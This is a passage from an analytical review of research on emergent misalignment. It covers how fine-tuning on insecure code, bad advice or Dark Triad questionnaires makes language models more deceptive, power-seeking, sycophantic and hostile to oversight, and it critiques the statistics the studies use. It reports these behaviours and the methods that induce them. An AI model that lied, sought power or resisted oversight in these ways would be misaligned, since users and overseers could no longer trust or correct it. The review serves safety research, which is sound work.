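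Li and colleagues take the pattern as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning turns a model into an evil character. When they instructed four models to be evil, the relation between distance and evil varied from strongly negative to strongly positive. So fine-tuning does not just make a model equally evil in every context. The pattern is weaker evidence against the Persona Selection Model, in which the prompt can affect which character the model plays.

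### Response length and apparent recovery

Misaligned models also seem to recover quickly. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned their insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment almost disappeared. Fine-tuning it on good health advice worked nearly as well. Good data on either subject may move the model back along the same direction that the harmful training moved it, but the recovery alone doesn't prove this.

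*An Emergent Mirage* gives a reason for caution. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment from the first round, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. The researchers then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned a second time.

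Perhaps the model had learned to give bad advice in short answers, and training on long answers hid this habit without removing it, but the study did not test this explanation. The study shows that the effect of a superficial difference between good and bad examples can look like a change in a model's character. Because it covers one model and mainly one dataset, it cannot establish that length explains GPT-4o's recovery.

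*An Emergent Mirage* found no reliable internal sign of misalignment. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp turn in the trained weights as misalignment appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* found a similar turn in the first round of training, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour, and later rounds showed no such turn.

### Shared components and shared causes

Models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful data might share the components that produce misalignment, as well as a direction. Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards misalignment.

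Three heads were among the top five in all three models. If each top five were a random choice from the 368 heads tested, the expected number in common would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. This overstates how surprising the overlap is, because some heads may have large effects after almost any fine-tuning. A better baseline would be the top five heads after training on several harmless datasets.

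Haseeb and Tahir also ran the opposite test, replacing the output of the top five heads in each misaligned model with the output from the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

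The heads clearly contribute to misalignment, and the answers did not become less coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When the researchers moved the heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another, the moved outputs had on average 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own outputs had on its preference for bad answers. But the test used only nine prompts and one training run per dataset. More importantly, all three datasets use the advice format, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions within that format. Repeating the test with insecure code would show whether the heads are also shared outside it.

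Shared components would still not prove a common cause. Vetter and colleagues found that the features best able to create misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from fine-tuned versions of the same models. A feature can therefore be capable of causing misalignment even if it isn't the one that fine-tuning strengthened.

The form of the training data seems to be one cause among several, along with its content. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of these documents did not produce coherent misalignment. After fine-tuning on questions and answers that another language model wrote from the same material, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% after fine-tuning on questions and answers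 based on random documents.

Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Answers that users had voted down had a stronger effect, but even the most popular answers caused some misalignment. A model is unlikely to infer a malicious character from popular chemistry answers, so part of the effect may come from fine-tuning that weakens its earlier safety training.

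Of the three claims about emergent misalignment, the best supported is that harmful behavior spreads well beyond the training task. Several groups have reproduced this in different models, and matched training on good answers mostly does not cause it. The claim that different harmful datasets move a model along a common direction is well supported only when the datasets have a similar format, and even then the direction may partly represent style. The claim that there is one common cause has the weakest support, since villainous personas, the format of the data and the loss of safety training could each contribute. Because most of these studies reduce misconduct to one score, they cannot show whether a model that has become more harmful has also become less honest, less fair or less loyal.

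## Which moral traits change together in language models

A model's misalignment score can rise because the model has become worse on every trait or much worse on one. Several studies from 2026 measured traits separately to find out which happens. Traits tend to change together, but deception is often an exception, and some of the joint change seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than from anything moral.

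### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

Domingues and colleagues produced 104 fine-tuned models by training eight open models on thirteen datasets, including insecure code, bad financial advice and wrong answers to maths problems. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight misbehaviours: abusive content, hostility to human oversight, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some of these are close to dishonesty, cruelty and unfairness, though they are not the moral foundations themselves.

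The researchers left out test questions on the subject of the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice did not score worse just for giving more of it. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

**shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)**

For example, a behaviour that rises from 60% to 80% has a shift of 0.5, and so does one that rises from 0% to 50%. The average shift across all datasets and behaviours was 0.23. Models trained on good answers hardly changed, averaging −0.02.

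Each fine-tuned model also answered the eight open-ended questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. The resulting misalignment rate correlated at 0.84 with the average of the eight shifts, so it is a fairly good measure of how much a model changed overall. It is less reliable for identifying what changed, as it left 40.5% of the variance in the separate shifts unexplained. Two models with the same misalignment rate typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where their gap was largest, while random variation in the test questions would produce a gap of only about 0.07.

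The average misalignment rate accounted for 79% of the variance in hostility to oversight and 76% in abusive content, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. After training on insecure code, the models' average rate was zero even though discrimination shifted by 0.18.

### A large shared component

Domingues and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis on the shifts. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance, and all eight misbehaviours loaded positively on it. By the formula from the first section, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.74 between behaviours, compared with 0.45 between people's self-rated virtues in the study by Helzer and colleagues. The effective number of dimensions was 1.63, calculated with a formula that gives small components less weight than the one used earlier. The earlier formula would give at most about 2.5.

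This apparently strong evidence for a single good-versus-bad axis depends on how the researchers prepared the data. They first subtracted each dataset's average shifts from the results for that dataset. The next table shows how this subtraction can affect the results, using two invented models and two invented datasets.

| Model and training data | Rise in lying | Rise in cruelty | Lying, minus dataset average | Cruelty, minus dataset average |
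|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible model, lies | 60 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Resistant model, lies | 20 | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Susceptible model, insults | 20 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Resistant model, insults | 0 | 20 | −10 | −20 |

Training on lies mainly increases lying, and training on insults mainly increases cruelty. Across the four rows, the increases in lying and cruelty are almost uncorrelated (−0.05). After the subtraction, their correlation rises to 0.8, because the only remaining difference is that one model is easier to corrupt than the other.

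The real models varied widely in how much they shifted. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.565 on average and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.001, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached less of Qwen's unusual architecture. So the large first component mostly reflects the tendency of models that resist one kind of corruption to resist others. The subtraction is a reasonable way to keep differences between datasets from distorting the correlations, but we need those differences to tell whether different kinds of bad training make a model bad in the same way.

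### Why deception stands apart

Deception dominated the second component, which accounted for 9.8% of the variance, and help with weapons dominated the third (4.1%). Honesty might therefore depend on something that the other behaviours don't share.

Poor measurement is another possible reason. Domingues and colleagues compared their two judge models with a human rater, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges' agreement with the rater was only 0.44 and 0.36 for deception, and 0.30 for both on weapons. If the judges partly confused deception with something else, its correlations with other behaviours would be misleading. The original models also gave deceptive answers 40% to 70% of the time, which left less room for an increase.

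But measurement error probably doesn't explain everything, since deception changed consistently. It had the largest shift of the eight behaviours in nine of the thirteen datasets. In Gemma-4-31B, its average shift was 0.425, and no other behaviour averaged more than 0.07. Training on good answers also reduced deception, by 0.11 on average, and left the other behaviours almost unchanged. This suggests that deception is easier to change than the rest, in either direction, though it could still share an axis with them.

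### Training one trait and measuring the rest

The training data in EMERGE is mostly wrong answers, which do not target a particular moral trait. Hunter and colleagues chose 24 traits, such as agreeableness, spitefulness and power-seeking, and tried to increase each one separately. They used four methods: an instruction to show the trait, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. They tested Qwen3.5-9B and its base model, as well as the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but did not use all four methods on every model.

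The researchers measured spillover, meaning the change in one trait when training or prompting targets another. They scaled each change using the standard deviation of that trait's scores. In a typical run, the other traits changed by about a quarter as much as the target. Spillover was fairly consistent across the three models, since the effects of fine-tuning on two of them predicted its effects on the third with a correlation of 0.71.

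Hunter and colleagues treated the altered versions of each model as a population of people and ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits to look for groups among them. They found three factors, which accounted for about half of the variance.

| Factor | Traits that rise together | Traits that fall as those rise |
|---|---|---|
| Self-importance | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk-taking (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) | None with a large loading |
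| Care | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), caring about animals (0.59) | Punitiveness (−0.68), spitefulness (−0.44) |
| Honesty and rules | Honesty-humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) | None with a large loading |

The factors were nearly the same in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92. Psychologists conventionally treat 0.85 as enough to call two factors the same. One of the three models was a base model, so assistant training cannot be the only reason these traits change together. The training examples could fully explain the pattern, however. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote most of them, and if its narcissistic characters also tend to take risks, every model trained on those examples will learn both traits.

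This grouping only partly matches how the traits group in humans. In the human research that Hunter and colleagues cite, narcissism and honesty-humility correlate at about −0.40, but in the language models they belong to different factors.

### How a general factor can disappear

The three factors Hunter and colleagues found don't rule out a single moral axis, because their method could not have found one. They used varimax rotation, which makes factors easier to interpret by giving each trait a high loading on as few of them as possible. It also keeps the factors uncorrelated, however the traits are related.

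Suppose that several measures of kindness correlate with each other at 0.8, several measures of honesty do too, and any measure of kindness correlates with any measure of honesty at 0.4. A general factor explains this well. Each measure has a loading of 0.63 on the general factor and 0.63 on a factor for its own group, because 0.63² is about 0.4:

- two measures of kindness: 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8
- one of kindness and one of honesty: 0.4

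Half of what the kindness measures have in common therefore comes from the general factor. Varimax would instead produce two uncorrelated factors. Each measure would have a loading of 0.86 on one and 0.23 on the other, which reproduces the same correlations:

- two measures of kindness: 0.86² + 0.23² ≈ 0.8
- one of kindness and one of honesty: 2 × 0.86 × 0.23 ≈ 0.4

Anyone who looks only at the high loadings will see two separate traits, because the general factor now appears as small loadings that are easy to ignore. To find it, researchers would need to use a rotation that lets factors correlate and then check whether they do.

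Hunter and colleagues also subtracted the average spillover for each elicitation method before the analysis. If fine-tuning on anything made a model less kind, less honest and more power-hungry, the subtraction would have removed that shared change. A general factor could still appear, but only in the differences between runs.

The number of factors also depends on which runs the analysis includes. When Hunter and colleagues used only the runs that raised a trait by fine-tuning, a standard test supported just one or two factors. Each model had only 14 to 18 such runs, too few to detect small factors reliably. Personality surveys don't select people for particular traits, but the researchers chose which traits to elicit, including several forms of ambition and self-importance. That choice had some influence on which factors were large.

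### Drift towards the base model

Hunter and colleagues call the shared change they removed "drift". They measure it as the average change in a trait across all the runs that targeted something else. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, care for the user fell by 0.99 on average, compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.56, and the model became more likely to claim that it was sentient.

Across the 24 traits, this drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between Qwen3.5-9B and its base model. Some of this correlation could arise because extreme scores tend to move towards the middle of the scale, but it was still 0.72 when the researchers controlled for the starting scores. This fits the earlier explanation that fine-tuning partly undoes the developers' assistant training.

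Drift could make unrelated traits look like a single axis. Suppose assistant training raised a model's kindness, honesty and refusal of harmful requests by 10 points each, through three separate mechanisms. If one round of fine-tuning undoes a fifth of that training, all three traits fall by 2 points. If another round undoes half, they all fall by 5. The traits will correlate perfectly across such runs, although their only connection is that the same developers trained them at the same time.

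If drift is the cause, training on harmless data should have a similar effect. Hunter and colleagues tested this with three datasets not meant to encourage any trait. Qwen3.5-9B again showed less care for the user and complied with more harmful requests, but the changes were only 0.34 and 0.15. Drift also predicted the results of individual fine-tuning runs quite well, with a correlation of 0.58, even though the prediction ignores which trait each run targeted.

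EMERGE suggests that drift is not the main cause of emergent misalignment, because the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers hardly got worse. The studies' results may differ partly because Hunter and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times as high, which could disturb a model's earlier training more. Good answers might also reinforce what the model learned as an assistant.

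An earlier experiment by Hunter and colleagues found a shared change inside the model too. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base to show different traits, and for each copy calculated the direction in which its activations had moved on neutral prompts. Every pair of directions had a positive cosine, even when the traits were meant to be opposites. On average, about half the length of each direction lay along one shared axis. When they removed that axis, the directions for opposite traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs.

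This shared axis cannot run from good to bad, because training a model to be honest and humble moved the model the same way along it as training it to acquire resources. It also cannot represent a return to the base model, since the experiment started from a base model. Similar directions in two harmful models are weak evidence of shared badness unless harmless training produces less similar directions.

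### Predictions from human psychology

If models learned from human text how traits go together, the correlations between traits in people should predict spillover. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to make these predictions using a summary of research on human personality. The predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the spillover observed in fine-tuning, and 0.41 for pairs of traits that are strongly correlated in people.

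This supports the argument from human text only modestly. Claude estimated how the human findings would apply to each pair of traits, so the test partly measures how good those estimates were. When the researchers let it guess without a theory, its predictions were about equally good (0.34 to 0.35). Human psychology may therefore have added little to what a language model would predict without it.

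Cooperation departed most from the human pattern. In people, cooperativeness tends to go with kindness. But averaged over the three models, fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered both agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52. A cooperative model may go along with whatever the user wants, including harm to someone else.

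Drift probably explains part of this result. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B for other traits lowered its care for the user by more than 0.52 on average, so the drop in care may have nothing to do with cooperation. The rise in harmful compliance is harder to attribute to drift, because it is larger than Qwen's usual drift of 0.56. This comparison is rough because the cooperation figures come from three models and the drift figures from one.

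Spillover was also often one-sided. Training for spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, but training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12, and training for narcissism did not raise it. Training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism left honesty-humility almost unchanged.

Correlations between human traits have no direction, so they cannot predict an asymmetry like this. The Persona Selection Model could explain it. Few decent people are spiteful for no reason, so spiteful examples suggest a thoroughly bad character, whereas a vain or ambitious person might be quite decent otherwise.

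### Steering towards dark traits

Steering is more selective than fine-tuning, which changes many things in a model at once. Berg and Lulla (2026) used steering in *Exploitation Without Deception* to test whether one kind of antisocial behaviour can change without the others. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct respond to 140 items from questionnaires about the Dark Triad, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that differed most between the two sets of responses, then strengthened three of them, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

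The steered model answered questions about twelve everyday situations, on a scale from 1 (least antisocial) to 5. Its average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15. Its scores for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage and for claiming credit for a team's work both rose from 2 to 4. But its scores for letting a colleague take the blame for its own mistake and for hiding a car's defect from a buyer stayed at 1.00. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may have separate mechanisms, and suggest that safety training has protected models especially well against deception.

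The evidence for this is weaker than the reported effect size implies. Berg and Lulla ran each condition five times and report a difference between the averages of more than ten standard deviations. But that standard deviation measures only how much one model's answers varied when it repeated the same questionnaire, which was very little. More repetitions would not strengthen the conclusion about deception, because it rests largely on two questions.

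Both questions also started at the lowest possible score. Steering could have made the model somewhat more willing to deceive, but not enough to choose a 2. This explanation is incomplete, because one of the three features on its own raised the score for ignoring bullying from 1 to 2. The deception scores could also rise. When Berg and Lulla instead told the model to act as a deeply Machiavellian person, it averaged 4.83 over twelve questions, or 58 points out of 60, so each deception question must have scored at least 3.

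The two deception items can therefore detect a large change, but steering did not produce one. A single axis could still explain this result if some acts require stronger steering than others. For example, a model might claim credit for other people's work when it is only slightly corrupted, but not sell a defective car until it is thoroughly corrupted.

Berg and Lulla also used a game in which the model knows the payoffs of two options and advises a trusting partner which to choose. Neither steering nor the Machiavellian instruction changed its advice, though the instruction had changed almost everything else. When the researchers swapped the payoffs, the model still recommended option B. It seems to have had a fixed preference for that option, so its advice is almost no evidence about its honesty.

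Some other results suggest that deception did increase. After steering, the model became more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when it benefited, which Berg and Lulla classed as exploitation. It also began to endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which they classed as a moral dilemma about harm. If both items are counted as deception, the distinction between exploitation and deception is much less clear.

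There is better evidence that the dark features do not form one simple axis. When strengthened separately, the manipulation feature increased exploitation but not aggression, while the feature for acting without consequences increased aggression and callousness. If the three features lay on a single axis from bad to good, weakening them all should have made the model better. It became slightly less Machiavellian and less psychopathic, but more narcissistic, and it endorsed harm in about 40% of the dilemmas, up from 20%.

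### Fine-tuning on dark traits

A related study got a different result for deception. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Llama model that Berg and Lulla used. They trained separate copies on questionnaires about Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy, with every item answered in the most extreme way for that trait. The smallest dataset had only 36 items.

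The researchers then measured all three traits with a different questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. They also gave the models moral dilemmas in which causing harm had no good justification, and three chances to gain by lying to a partner. The table shows averages across the models.

| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Unjustified harm endorsed | Lies (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
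| Nothing | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 22% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 54% | 1.43 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 40% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 50% | 1.53 |

Training a model on narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy raised all three traits. Models trained on narcissism gained slightly more in Machiavellianism and psychopathy than in narcissism. They also lied more and endorsed more harm, although narcissism is mainly about self-importance. Among the studies that measured traits separately, this result comes closest to what a single moral disposition would produce.

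The increase in lying also makes the steering result look less general. The original models in this study already lied about a third of the time, so the rate could rise or fall. Fine-tuning may also have been a stronger intervention than steering. It raised psychopathy by 1.4 points in models trained on that trait, about the same as steering did, but it raised Machiavellianism by at least 1.1 points in every group, compared with 0.56 from steering.

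However, in both the training and most of the tests, the model read a statement or a short scenario and picked an answer. The models may have learned to answer questionnaires as a bad person would, and might behave normally elsewhere. This is a serious possibility because Li and colleagues found that emergent misalignment is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. Half of the training answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the models did not simply learn to agree with everything.

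Averages can also hide differences between models. The standard deviation for psychopathy was above 1 in every group of dark models, so some models changed far more than others. Lulla and colleagues tested each version five times, but these tests still covered only seven different models.

### Training on a single moral foundation

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on violations of one moral foundation, such as disloyalty, and then measured whether it also violated the others. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* steered models along the direction for each foundation but did not train them on violations.

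The closest study is *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, by Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026). They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves on six scales, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. On a combined scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), their average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training, then fell to 0.19 after the corrective training. All six ratings changed in the same direction.

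Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models the revised moral foundations questionnaire. Harmful training changed their answers overall, but not significantly on authority, where the original models were close to neutral. Respect for authority might be separate from the other foundations, but a neutral score would also stay neutral if harmful training mostly reverses a model's opinions or makes them more random. Neither dataset was about a particular foundation, since a wrong trivia answer is not especially cruel, disloyal or impure.

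A proper test would train one copy of a model on cruelty, another on cheating, a third on disloyalty and so on, then measure every kind of misconduct in every copy. Copies trained on harmless examples in the same format would show how much of the change was drift caused by the training itself. The test would also have to give the models real opportunities to cheat or betray someone, because a questionnaire measures only what a model endorses.
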